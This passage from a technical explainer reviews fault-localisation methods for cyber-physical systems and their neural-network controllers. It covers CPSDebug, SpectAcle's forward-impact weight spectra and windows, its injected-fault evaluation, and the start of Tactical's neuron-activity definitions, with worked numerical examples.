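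The segments it collects are enough on their own to prove the violation, and how much it must collect depends on the formula. "Always φ" is false if φ fails at a single instant. "Eventually φ" is false only if φ fails at every instant of the interval. "φ₁ and φ₂" is false if either one fails.

Suppose a rule applies to an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface that pitches the nose up or down. Whenever the pilot's command rises above a threshold, the elevator must come close to the commanded position within two seconds and then stay close for one second. (The numbers are invented.) If the command rises above the threshold at second 10, the elevator passes if it stays close for a full second starting at any moment between seconds 10 and 12. If it is too far away at both second 11 and second 12, it fails, because every such one-second stretch includes at least one of those instants. The rise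 at second 10 and the two bad readings are therefore enough to prove the violation without the rest of the record.

In 2018, Bartocci and colleagues connected these segments to the internal states and transitions of a Simulink model. They then applied spectrum-based localisation to the combined results of several tests to find the states and transitions most likely to explain the fault. They demonstrated the method on one automotive model and one aviation model. A spectrum built this way can leave out activity unrelated to the violation.

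A ranked list still doesn't explain how a fault led to a failure. CPSDebug, which Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*, introduced for this purpose, works in five steps:

1. It runs the tests, records the model's internal signals, and uses the STL specification to separate passing runs from failing ones.
2. From the passing runs, it infers rules that the signals always obey, such as "this mode is always 2 or 3".
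3. It checks the failing run against these rules and notes when each signal first breaks one.
4. It groups the violations by time.
5. It shows the engineer which blocks misbehaved in each group, in order.

In the aircraft elevator example, one position sensor breaks at second 2 and another at second 4. CPSDebug inferred 96 rules from 149 passing runs, and the failing run violated 17 of them. The violations fell into two groups, at about 2 and 4 seconds, and the earlier group included the output of the first broken sensor. The elevator still followed the pilot's commands at that point because the backup systems could handle a single failure, so an engineer who looked only at the aircraft's visible behaviour would have seen nothing wrong for another two seconds.

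Bartocci and colleagues evaluated CPSDebug on four kinds of planted fault. It found the origin of the two broken sensors, a pair of hydraulic failures, and a wrong entry in a look-up table of an automatic transmission. It missed the fourth, a wrong condition for changing state in the same transmission. That fault altered only the timing of the changes, and the inferred rules don't include time. Three engineers who reviewed some of the output found it useful or somewhat useful, although two of them couldn't clearly follow the chain of cause and effect.

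The transmission results are more relevant to everyday debugging than the elevator results. For the elevator, the passing runs came from a fault-free model, so CPSDebug could learn normal behaviour from them. For the transmission, every run came from the faulty model, as would happen if an engineer had to find an unknown error. CPSDebug still located the faulty table entry, flagging 4 of the model's 51 variables.

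*CPSDebug* and the elevator tests use whatever passing runs are available. *Search Based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (2022) instead describes a method that searches for a passing test as close as possible to the failing one, then compares the two runs and gives the engineer a list of suspicious blocks. Choosing a close match removes differences unrelated to the failure.

### Why blocks are easier to blame than weights

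A Simulink block usually has a recognisable function. A position sensor should report the position, and a wrong signal stands out when compared with passing runs. Engineers who find the broken sensor know what a working one would do. The planted error in the 1/x table also had a right answer, since the entry for x = 2 should be 0.5. A single weight has no recognisable function and no correct value to restore. In the braking example, changing either of two weights or adding a bias would have prevented the violation.

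It is also easier to record which blocks and table entries mattered in a run than which weights did, because every weight takes part in every inference. A transmission model uses different table entries at different engine speeds, and a state machine is in only some of its states during a run.

Engineers could try treating neurons like Simulink signals, recording their outputs and learning the normal range of each. That would run into the feedback problem from the second toy plant. A neuron's output can leave its normal range because an earlier mistake has put the car in an unfamiliar situation, where the neuron is responding correctly. Even if the neuron were at fault, its output wouldn't identify the faulty weight. In a layer with 20 inputs, each neuron's output is computed from 20 weights and a bias, any of which could be wrong. To rank weights, a method has to measure each weight's contribution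 to a single inference, then combine those measurements over a run.

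## SpectAcle: ranking weights by their influence before the violation

SpectAcle, which Lyu and colleagues published in April 2025, builds a spectrum for every weight by counting moments instead of whole tests. At each moment of a run, it checks whether the weight is among the most influential in its layer. It then adds to one of the weight's four counts, depending on the result of that check and whether the run satisfied the specification. The engineer chooses a suspiciousness formula, the number k of weights per layer that count as influential, and the length s of the final list.

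The method has four phases:

1. Run the tests, and cut each failing run at the violation onset.
2. Compute every weight's forward impact at every remaining moment.
3. Treat the k weights with the highest forward impact in each layer as "executed", and build the spectra.
4. Score the spectra and return the s most suspicious weights.

### Cutting the runs

SpectAcle records the network's input, each neuron's output and the control action for every inference in a test. It keeps the whole record of a passing run but cuts a failing run's record at the onset τ, which it finds using trace diagnostics. According to *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a monitor that reports when the failure occurred improves localisation.

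The cut can remove most of a run. In a 50-second test, the braking example would keep only 64 of its 500 inferences.

### Computing forward impact

A weight influences the control action in two steps: it affects its own neuron, and that neuron affects the network's output. Forward impact multiplies an estimate of the first effect by an estimate of the second:

share = (weight × input) ÷ (sum of |weight × input| over all the neuron's weights)

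forward impact = |share × gradient|

The input is the output of the neuron at the other end of the connection. The gradient, ∂O_c/∂O, is the rate at which the control action O_c changes when the neuron's output O changes.

The neuron from the earlier example has inputs 2 and 0.3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, which the formula ignores. The products of the inputs and weights are 1.0 and −0.3, and their absolute values add up to 1.3. The first weight's share is therefore 1.0/1.3 = 0.77, and the second's is −0.3/1.3 = −0.23. If raising the neuron's output by 0.1 lowers the car's acceleration by 0.2 m/s², the gradient is −2 and the forward impacts are 1.54 and 0.46.

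The two forward impacts add up to 2, the size of the gradient. The same holds for every neuron with at least one nonzero input product: the forward impacts of its weights add up to the size of its gradient. This normalization discards the size of the products. If the inputs were 0.02 and 0.003, the forward impacts would still be 1.54 and 0.46, although the two weights would now contribute almost nothing to the neuron's sum. In the first version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues used the plain product of weight and input, which does shrink with the inputs, but they applied it only to the last layer, where there are no further neurons between the weight and the output.

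The formula also uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output after the activation function, so it doesn't account for whether ReLU has set that output to zero. If the second weight is −5, the neuron outputs zero, and a small change in either weight would not affect the car. But the products are 1.0 and −1.5, so the published formula still gives the weights forward impacts of 0.8 and 1.2.

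Sohn and colleagues warn that the weight with the highest impact may not be the cause of a mistake. Arachne uses the gradient of the loss to address this. SpectAcle can't compute a loss, so it relies on the comparison with passing runs.

### Choosing the top k

Since a network uses all of its weights in every inference, SpectAcle needs a stricter definition of "executed". It ranks the weights in each hidden layer by forward impact and counts the top k as executed at that moment. Ranking each layer separately prevents a layer with large gradients from supplying all the weights counted as executed.

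In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues set k to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the number of weights that had any forward impact before the onset across the whole test suite. They presumably counted the weights in each layer separately, because if the total covered two equal layers, half of it would admit every weight in both. They went no higher than 50% because a large k would count too many irrelevant weights as executed, and they warn that a very small k may leave out too many weights.

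By definition, the ranking covers every connection that leads into a hidden layer, including those from the network's inputs, but the experiments seem to have covered fewer. Lyu and colleagues list 200 weights for the smaller cruise controller, which has three hidden layers of ten neurons. That equals the number of connections between the hidden layers (2 × 10 × 10), and the counts for the other feed-forward controllers fit the same pattern. If these counts describe what SpectAcle ranked, it left out the weights that multiply the sensor readings directly.

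### Building the spectrum

Lyu and colleagues demonstrate the remaining steps on a controller with two weights, w₁ and w₂, in one hidden layer. The suite has two tests. The first run passes and has four moments, t₀ to t₃. The second breaks the specification at t₂, so only three of its moments count. With k = 1, the weight with the higher forward impact counts as executed (in bold):

| Run | Weight | t₀ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
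|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | w₁ | **0.7** | **0.9** | 0.6 | **1.1** |
| Passing | w₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Failing | w₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Failing | w₂ | **0.4** | **0.9** | **2.3** | – |

In the passing run, w₁ is executed at three of the four moments, so it has EP = 3 and NP = 1. The weight w₂ is executed at only one of them, so it has EP = 1 and NP = 3. In the failing run, w₂ is executed at all three moments and w₁ at none.

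SpectAcle multiplies the counts from each failing run by a scaling factor, because otherwise the run would carry less evidence than a passing run merely because it was cut short. In the simplest case, the factor is T/τ, the full length of the run divided by the time to the onset. The failing run here has three moments out of four, so the factor is 4/3, and three executions count as four.

| Weight | EP | NP | EF | NF | Jaccard score |
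|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 ÷ (0 + 4 + 3) = 0 |
| w₂ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 ÷ (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 |

With s = 1, SpectAcle returns w₂.

The top-k rule records only whether a weight's forward impact is among the k largest, not by how much it leads. At t₃ of the passing run, w₁ leads by 1.1 to 0.2, and at t₂ w₂ leads by only 0.8 to 0.6, but each lead adds one to the count. The scaling factor can also become large. If a 50-second test fails after half a second, each of the five inferences before the violation counts a hundred times.

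The suspiciousness formulas can also favour weights that are always influential. Suppose the suite has as many passing runs as failing ones, and one weight is in the top k at every moment of every run. Its Jaccard score is 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5. A second weight is in the top k for half of the time in failing runs and a tenth of the time in passing runs. It scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.45 and ranks lower, although its influence differs far more between passing and failing runs. Tarantula reverses the order, giving the first weight 0.5 and the second 0.83.

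### Two ways to count the moments before a violation

SpectAcle has two versions, because the time of the wrong decisions is unknown. The unweighted version counts all the inferences up to the onset equally, which Lyu and colleagues call a constant window. The weighted version counts later inferences more, using a curve called the Hamming window:

Ω(t) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(πt/τ)

The value is 0.08 at the start of the run, 0.54 halfway to the onset and 1 at the onset. The curve is a standard tool for smoothing data in signal processing, where it normally rises and falls symmetrically. SpectAcle uses only the rising half.

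The scaling factor has to allow for the window, so its general form is

β = T ÷ ∫₀^τ Ω(t) dt.

For the constant window, Ω is 1 and β is T/τ, as before. For the Hamming window, the cosine term integrates to zero over the interval, leaving 0.54τ, so β is T/(0.54τ). If the braking example were part of a 50-second test, each inference would count 7.8 times under the constant window. Under the Hamming window, the first inference would count 1.2 times and one at the onset 14.5 times. With either window, the inferences in the failing run count for as much in total as those in a passing run.

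SpectAcle applies the window only to failing runs. In passing runs, every inference adds 1 in both versions, which creates a bias under the constant window. Suppose a weight is in the top k only during the first two seconds of every drive, while the car settles to a steady speed. Those two seconds make up 4% of the count in a passing run of 50 seconds, but 20% in a run that fails at second 10. The weight looks five times as prominent in the failing run, although it was in the top k for the same two seconds in both.

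The Hamming window happens to remove this bias almost completely, because it gives the first fifth of a failing run only about 4% of the total weighting. Lyu and colleagues report that the weighted version usually ranks faulty weights higher, which they take as confirmation that decisions close to the violation deserve more attention. Some of the improvement could instead come from discounting the start of the run.

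### Does the error lie close to the violation?

In the braking example, the late decisions were the right ones. The windows distribute the count over its 64 decisions as follows:

| Decisions at | What the controller did | Constant window | Hamming window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.1 s | Didn't brake, when a tenth of a second of braking would have prevented the violation | 19% | 4% |
| 1.2–4.6 s | Didn't brake, but could still recover | 55% | 49% |
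| 4.7–4.9 s | Missed the last chance | 5% | 8% |
| 5.0–6.3 s | Braked fully | 22% | 39% |

The Hamming window increases the share of evidence from the three decisions that missed the last chance, but it increases the share from the correct braking even more. The final 1.38 seconds, when the controller did nothing wrong, now account for almost two fifths of the evidence against its weights.

This can change which weight comes first. Treat the single neuron that carries out the braking rule, with its speed weight of 0.75 and its gap weight of −1, as a hidden layer with k = 1. Both weights share the same gradient, so the larger product decides which one is executed. The gap weight has the larger product whenever the car isn't braking, and the speed weight has it whenever the car is. (The products are equal at exactly t = 5 s, and this calculation counts that decision towards the speed weight.)

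Now add one passing run, in which the lead car also drives at 20 m/s and the ego car never has to brake. The gap weight is executed throughout. With each run's total set to 1, the spectra and Jaccard scores are:

| Window | Weight | EP | NP | EF | NF | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Speed | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Constant | Gap | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Hamming | Speed | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
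| Hamming | Gap | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The constant window ranks the gap weight first, and the Hamming window ranks the speed weight first. If the speed weight should have been 0.85, the Hamming window ranks the faulty weight first, but it does so because that weight was influential while the car was braking correctly. If the gap weight should have been −0.9 instead, the network, both runs and the rankings would all be the same.

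The idea that errors lie close to the violation is more plausible for some plants than for others. In a system that responds almost immediately, the last few decisions would matter most, but a controller that lets a car close in for five seconds before braking makes its mistake early. The Hamming window doesn't account for this difference, because its shape depends only on the time from the start of the run to the onset. If the car followed the lead car safely for 40 seconds before the braking example began, the wrong decisions would still come the same number of seconds before the violation, but the safe 40 seconds would receive about 75% of the count under the Hamming window and 86% under the constant window.

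Lyu and colleagues defend the weighted version on the ground that their tests are short, lasting just long enough to check the specification. They agree that the method would benefit from a better way to find the moment at which the controller's decisions become responsible, and they suggest the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events. They summarise it in three conditions for an event A to be the cause of an event B:

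- A happens before B.
- If A had not happened and everything else had stayed the same, B would not have happened.
- A is minimal, so no part of it would meet the first two conditions alone.

In the braking example, each of the first twelve decisions passes this test on its own if the other commands stay fixed, while the three decisions that missed the last chance pass only as a group. Yet the Hamming window gives the first twelve together only 4% of the count.

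Lyu and colleagues consider the second condition very difficult to check, because an engineer would have to override the controller, force a different action and see whether the violation disappears. They leave this to future work. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) have since applied actual causality to a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and look for a smallest set of obstacles that still makes the car crash in the same way when the others are removed. This explains the crash by the car's surroundings but doesn't identify which decisions or weights were wrong. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) notes that little work so far connects causal analysis to such systems, whose inputs vary continuously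 and whose runs extend over time.

### Weights that are wrong because they are too small

SpectAcle looks for weights that influenced bad decisions, so it has trouble finding the fault when a controller fails because a weight had too little influence.

Suppose the neuron with inputs 2 and 0.3 should make the car brake. With the correct weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, it outputs 0.9, and the gradient of −2 turns this into 1.8 m/s² of braking. If training had left the first weight at 0.01 instead, the sum would be 0.02 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.08. ReLU would set the output to zero, so the neuron would contribute no braking.

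| Weight | Value | Product | Share | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (faulty) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Second (correct) | −1 | −0.3 | −0.94 | 1.88 |

The correct weight now has fifteen times the forward impact of the faulty one. If the top k includes the correct weight but not the faulty one, the failing run counts as evidence against the correct weight. The faulty weight gets EF = 0 for these moments. Every formula that SpectAcle uses has EF in the numerator, so the faulty weight scores zero if it enters the top k in some passing runs but never in a failing one.

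The two-weight example contains the same pattern. In the safe run, w₁ was the more influential weight at three of the four moments, but in the failing run it had almost no influence. If the controller failed because w₁ stopped contributing, w₁ is the weight to repair, yet it receives the lowest possible score. The example doesn't provide enough information to determine which explanation is correct.

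SpectAcle treats a neuron's activation as a possible cause of a wrong action, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's failure to activate could equally be responsible. They plan to cover this case in future work, along with other ways of computing forward impact, which they call the core factor in the method's effectiveness.

The formulas could also score inactivity if EF were swapped with NF and EP with NP. In the two-weight example, w₁ would then score 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 and w₂ would score 0. This would help find a weight that is influential in safe drives and loses its influence in unsafe ones. It would do little to find the weight of 0.01, which is likely to be outside the top k in every run and would then have the same spectrum as the many weights that are supposed to be small.

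## How well SpectAcle finds injected faults

SpectAcle, like Arachne, was tested on artificial faults. Lyu and colleagues took working controllers, changed between one and five weights at random, and looked for the changed weights in SpectAcle's list.

### The working controllers

The four plants are Simulink models. Lyu and colleagues gave each plant two feed-forward controllers of different sizes. They also gave the steam condenser a recurrent controller, which feeds some of its earlier values back into the network.

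| Plant | What the controller sets | Hidden layers | Weights | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Acceleration | 3 of 10 neurons; 3 of 15 | 200; 450 | 2 |
| Engine fuel control | Commanded fuel | 3 of 15; 4 of 15 | 450; 675 | 2 |
| Steam condenser | Cooling-water flow | 4 of 10; 4 of 15; recurrent, 3 neurons | 300; 675; 18 | 1 |
| Water tank | Water flow | 3 of 5; 3 of 15 | 50; 450 | 1 |

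Pairing each controller with its plant's specifications gives 13 combinations. The fuel controllers and the recurrent one came from earlier work, and Lyu and colleagues trained the other six.

These are small control problems. According to *Benchmarks*, a web page describing the plants, the cruise controller takes three inputs: the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed. The feed-forward condenser controllers take only the difference between the actual and target pressure.

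Each of the 13 combinations has its own suite of 100 random tests, and the original controller passes all of them.

### Breaking them

Lyu and colleagues then took each weight in turn:

1. They found the smallest and largest weights in the network and widened that range by half.
2. They gave the chosen weight a random value from the widened range.
3. They ran the 100 tests and kept the altered controller if its safety rate was between 10% and 90%. Otherwise they tried another value, up to 20 times.

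The researchers made two-fault controllers by merging pairs of single-fault controllers, and made controllers with up to five faults in the same way. Each merged controller had to have a lower safety rate than either of its source controllers, so that the faults didn't cancel out. The two feed-forward condenser controllers had too few single faults to merge, so the researchers changed several weights directly.

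| Changed weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty controllers | 574 | 1,887 | 1,471 | 1,195 | 940 | 6,067 |

The faulty controllers are less varied than their total number suggests. Without the feed-forward condenser controllers, there are 5,780, made from only 551 single-weight changes used alone or in combination.

The limits on the safety rate ensure that every suite contains both passing and failing runs, which SpectAcle needs. But they also exclude controllers that fail only occasionally, such as the *AUTOREPAIR* cruise controller with a safety rate of 97.4%. Such controllers are the most likely to get through ordinary testing.

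The limits also restricted which weights could be faulty. Lyu and colleagues had 5,025 weights to try, counting each feed-forward network once per specification, and only 554 of them (11%) produced a usable single fault. These counts exclude the recurrent network because the paper reports 20 single-fault versions of it but lists only 18 weights. For the other 89%, none of the values they tried gave a safety rate in the required range. Changing some of those weights may have caused nearly every test to fail, but changing many of them probably had too little effect.

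### Measuring the ranking

The detection rate is the average share of changed weights that appear in SpectAcle's list. It depends on the length of the list, so Lyu and colleagues computed it for every length up to 20% of the network's weights. They considered longer lists unreasonable for a localisation method. They then measured the area under the curve of detection rate against list length, scaled to equal the average detection rate over those lengths.

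Suppose one of a network's 450 weights is faulty and the longest list has 90 weights. If the faulty weight ranks first, the area is close to 1. If it ranks 45th, only the longer half of the lists include it, so the area is about 0.5. The average list has about 45 weights, or 10% of the network, so lists chosen at random would include the faulty weight about 10% of the time, giving an area of about 0.10.

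The table below gives the areas for the Kulczynski2 formula, the Hamming window and the "mid-low" setting, where k is 20% of the weights with any forward impact. Kulczynski2 did best of the five formulas in these tests, although Tactical did best with a different formula. The activation baseline, which also uses the Hamming window here, is a simpler version of SpectAcle that counts a weight as executed whenever its forward impact is above zero.

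| Controller and specification | Faulty controllers | SpectAcle | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1, gap and speed | 467 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Cruise 1, recovery | 712 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Cruise 2, gap and speed | 534 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Cruise 2, recovery | 752 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Fuel 1, 20% limit | 447 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Fuel 1, recovery | 584 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Fuel 2, 20% limit | 427 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
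| Fuel 2, recovery | 515 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Condenser 1 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Condenser 2 | 128 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Condenser, recurrent | 27 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Tank 1 | 477 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Tank 2 | 838 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

SpectAcle beats random choice on all 13 combinations, and its average of 0.31 is about three times the random score. The two highest scores come from condenser controllers with few faulty versions. If every faulty controller counts equally, the average falls to 0.26.

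Lyu and colleagues chose the formula and settings using the same faulty controllers they report results on, which could slightly inflate the scores. The effect is probably small, because even picking the best window and the best k separately for each combination would raise the average only from 0.31 to 0.33.

### Does it find most of the faults?

According to the abstract, SpectAcle "can detect most of the faults", but the abstract doesn't give a list length. The areas limit how short that list could be.

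The average area is 0.31, which means the average detection rate can't pass 50% until the list includes at least about 8% of the weights, or 35 weights in a network of 450. A longer list includes everything on a shorter one, so the detection rate never falls as the list grows. If it passed 50% at a list of 5% of the weights, it would stay above 50% for the remaining three quarters of the range, and the area would be at least 0.375. If the rate rises steadily from zero, it passes 50% at about 16% of the weights, or 73 weights in the same network.

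The claim is safest for condenser 2 and the recurrent condenser controller, whose detection rates average more than 50% over the whole range. It is doubtful for the six combinations with areas below 0.25. If their detection rates rose steadily, they would still be under 50% at the maximum length of 20%, and the rate for cruise 2 with the recovery rule would reach only 30%.

Most of the weights on any long list are harmless. If three of 450 weights are faulty, a list of 90 must include at least 87 that aren't, so the false discovery rate is at least 96.7%. Lyu and colleagues therefore also report the lowest area a perfect ranking could achieve for this rate.

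On the eleven combinations with at least 200 weights, SpectAcle's area for the false discovery rate is between 0.90 and 0.97. Random choice gives 0.93 to 0.98, and a perfect ranking gives the minimum, which is between 0.73 and 0.91. On cruise 2 with the recovery rule, SpectAcle scores 0.968, compared with 0.971 for random choice and 0.850 for a perfect ranking. Across all the feed-forward controllers, SpectAcle's improvement over random choice is between 2% and 29% of the improvement a perfect ranking would give.

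The areas for the two smallest networks aren't comparable with the others. Tank 1 has 50 weights, of which about three are faulty on average, so 94% of randomly chosen weights should be harmless. But the reported area for random choice is only 0.76, presumably because the calculation leaves out part of the range when a list can hold at most ten weights.

### The window, the baseline and the running time

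Lyu and colleagues compared the two windows on every combination of controller, specification, k, formula and list length. The Hamming window did better in 62.9% of these comparisons and the constant window in 31.8%, with the rest tied.

The Hamming window wins often, but by small margins. With Kulczynski2 and the mid-low k, its average area is 0.308, compared with 0.305 for the constant window. The largest gain is on tank 2, from 0.28 to 0.31.

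The constant window won more often on four of the 13 combinations, including all three condenser controllers. The condenser's specification applies only from second 30 to second 35, so SpectAcle keeps almost all of each failing run. That largely removes the constant window's bias towards weights that are active at the start of every run. This suggests that the Hamming window helps elsewhere partly by discounting the start, but three controllers for one plant are weak evidence.

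The activation baseline is harder to beat than random choice. SpectAcle beats it overall, but not on cruise 2. With the gap-and-speed rule, the baseline is slightly ahead with the Hamming window and ties SpectAcle at 0.19 with the constant window. With the recovery rule, the baseline scores 0.27, while SpectAcle reaches only 0.22 with its best setting. SpectAcle's score on that combination generally improves as k grows, so the top-k rule may be excluding the faulty weights. This is one of the combinations where a violation's onset comes before the controller has run out of time to recover, but the baseline does not outscore SpectAcle on cruise 1 with the same rule.

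The method is quick enough for networks of this size. On average, it took about nine minutes on a server with two graphics cards: 311.6 seconds to simulate the test suite, 189.5 seconds to compute forward impact, and 41.8 seconds to build the spectra and scores. The total ranged from about one minute for the recurrent network to twelve for condenser 2. Simulation time grows with the number of tests, and the time to compute forward impact grows with both the number of tests and the number of weights.

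### Faults that are easy to find

As with Arachne, the choice of faults may have favoured a method that ranks weights by influence. The experiment included a weight only if changing it broke at least a tenth of the tests, so each included weight probably had a strong influence on the controller. Some of SpectAcle's lead over random choice may therefore come from finding influential weights, whether or not they are faulty. Ranking weights by average forward impact, without comparing passing and failing runs, would have measured this effect, but the experiment did not include that baseline.

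Many of the faulty weights may also have been easy to spot. If a network's weights run from −2 to 3, the widened range runs from −3 to 4.5, and a third of it lies outside the original range. A weight set to a value in that third would be the largest or smallest in the network, and an engineer could find it by sorting the weights. In the Tactical experiments, Lyu and colleagues drew new values only from the original range, which avoids this problem.

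A list of 20% of the weights is manageable for tank 1, where it contains ten, but much less so for the largest controllers here, where it contains 135. Single-weight faults also become harder to create as networks grow. For all six specifications, a smaller share of weights produced a usable fault in the larger feed-forward controller than in the smaller one. The share fell from 46% of 50 weights to 16% of 450 for the water tank, and from 4% of 300 to under 2% of 675 for the condenser. In a much larger network, changing one weight might rarely make a tenth of the tests fail, so this kind of experiment would have few faults to study.

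Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that SpectAcle's results depend heavily on the list length and on the changes they made to the weights. They report results for many list lengths but don't test other kinds of change. They also point out that the experiments cover both feed-forward and recurrent controllers, although the only recurrent one has 18 weights and 27 faulty versions.

### Injected faults and badly trained networks

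An injected fault changes a few weights, and restoring their old values repairs the controller. Errors from ordinary training may be spread over many weights, because training adjusts all of them together.

Suppose a neuron should command 2 m/s² of braking by adding up 100 equal contributions of 0.02. The car brakes at only 1.5 m/s² if one contribution changes to −0.48, or if every contribution falls to 0.015. In the first case, the changed weight has by far the largest share of the neuron's total, so its forward impact stands out. In the second, all 100 weights are wrong, but each still has a 1% share, as in the working controller, and no ranking of them would help an engineer.

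The rule for combining faults makes injected faults even less like those that training produces. It rejects combinations in which one change compensates for another, but weights trained together can easily compensate for each other's errors.

Researchers who test image classifiers and similar networks also disagree about how to create artificial faults. Some change the weights of a trained network, as Lyu and colleagues do. Others put a mistake into the training program or its data and retrain the network. *MuFF* (2025) notes that people can't interpret changes to individual weights, which makes the changes hard to connect to real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) similarly questions whether such changes capture developers' actual mistakes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) evaluates localisation and repair tools on faults introduced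 before training.

Some experimental evidence supports this preference. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) report that in their earlier comparison, faults introduced before training resembled real faults more closely than changes made to trained networks. They then built a tool that predicts how a fault introduced before training would alter all of a network's weights, and tested it on 12 classifiers with real faults. The networks it altered behaved more like the faulty ones than those altered by DeepMutation++, which edits trained networks using fixed rules. However, the tool had no statistically significant advantage over random changes of the same overall size, so the realism may have come partly from the size and spread of the changes. The experiment involved only classifiers, so it is indirect evidence about controllers.

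Retraining is slow. In one comparison that Ahmed and colleagues cite, testing a small digit classifier took less than 49 minutes with edited weights and more than 123 hours with retraining. A more basic problem for localisation is that retraining doesn't give engineers a list of faulty weights, so they can't compute a detection rate. If they removed every hard-braking drive from the training data and trained the cruise controller again, the fault would be realistic, but almost every weight might change.

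Injected faults solve that problem and make a reasonable minimum test. A method that can't find one badly wrong weight in an otherwise good controller is unlikely to find subtler errors. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a badly trained controller.

In the Tactical paper, Lyu and colleagues defend their injected faults as an attempt to emulate real ones, similar to the changes made by an established testing tool. They also produced six controllers, with between 450 and 1,800 weights, whose faults arose naturally. To get these, they tried different network designs and training algorithms until a trained controller failed some of its tests. Nobody knows which neurons in these controllers are faulty, so Lyu and colleagues couldn't measure a detection rate and used them to test repair instead.

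## Tactical: ranking neurons by their activity over time

Tactical, which Lyu and colleagues published in May 2025, a few weeks after SpectAcle, records only the outputs of the neurons and decides once per test whether each neuron was active. It gives the highest ranks to neurons that are active mostly in failing tests. This takes much less information than SpectAcle, which has to compute every weight's forward impact at every moment of every run.

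### One count per test

The engineer supplies a test suite, an STL specification, a definition of "active" and a suspiciousness formula. Tactical then works as follows:

1. It runs each test and records every neuron's output throughout.
2. If the test fails, it finds the violation onset τ with trace diagnostics and ignores everything after it. If the test passes, it keeps the whole run.
3. It checks whether each neuron was active in the part of the run it kept.
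4. It adds one to one of the neuron's four counts: active or inactive, in a passing or a failing test.
5. It computes the suspiciousness scores and returns the s neurons with the highest.

A 50-second drive with 500 inferences therefore adds one to a neuron's spectrum, whereas SpectAcle would add 500 to a weight's spectrum. A neuron active for half a second counts as much as one active for the whole drive.

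Counting whole tests weights each test equally without a scaling factor, but it biases the ranking against neurons that are active only briefly. A passing run is longer than the part Tactical keeps of a failing one, so a neuron has more time to become active in a passing run. Suppose a harmless neuron has a 5% chance of becoming active in any given second. It will be active in 92% of passing runs that last 50 seconds, but in only 40% of runs that fail at second 10. Its Tarantula score is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.92) = 0.30. If a faulty neuron behaves the same way in passing runs but has a 10% chance per second before a violation, it is active in 65% of the failing runs and scores 0.41. A neuron that is active in every test scores 0.5, so it ranks above the faulty one.

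### Eight definitions of activity

For a single image, DeepFault could simply check whether a neuron's output exceeded a threshold. A controller's neuron has an output at every moment of a run, and there are many ways to turn that series into a yes or no. Lyu and colleagues took theirs from the coverage measures of the falsification tool FalsifAI. An early paper in this line of work, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, proposed four such measures. Tactical has eight, and the engineer picks one:

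- **Instant activation:** the output exceeds a threshold h at some moment.
- **Instant top-k:** at some moment, the output is among the k highest in the neuron's layer.
- **Persistent activation:** the output stays above h for a whole interval of length Δ.
- **Persistent top-k:** the output stays among the k highest for a whole interval of length Δ.
- **Positive differential:** the output rises by more than h within an interval of length Δ.
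- **Negative differential:** the output falls by more than h within such an interval.
- **Monotonic increase:** the output rises without a break throughout such an interval.
- **Monotonic decrease:** the output falls without a break throughout such an interval.

The hope is that different patterns go with different kinds of control action. A persistently high output might belong to a steady command, such as holding the brake, and a quick change to a short one. If O(t) is the neuron's output at time t, three of the definitions read:

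- Instant activation: O(t) > h for some t in [0, τ].
- Persistent activation: for some t in [0, τ − Δ], O(t′) > h for every t′ in [t, t + Δ].
- Positive differential: for some t in [0, τ − Δ], there are moments t₁ < t₂ in [t, t + Δ] with O(t₂) − O(t₁) > h.

For a passing run, τ is the end of the test. Consider a neuron with these outputs (the numbers are invented):

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
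|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With h = 0.6 and Δ = 1 second, the definitions disagree:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instant activation | Active | The output is 0.9 at 1.5 s |
| Persistent activation | Inactive | Only one reading is above 0.6 |
| Positive differential | Active | The output rises by 0.7 between 1 and 1.5 s |
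| Negative differential | Inactive | The largest fall within one second is 0.5 |
| Monotonic increase | Inactive | The output never rises for a full second |
| Monotonic decrease | Inactive | The fall pauses at 0.4 |

The top-k definitions also depend on the outputs of the other neurons in the layer. If two other neurons have outputs of 1.1 and 0.5 at 1.5 seconds, this neuron is in the top two but not the top one.

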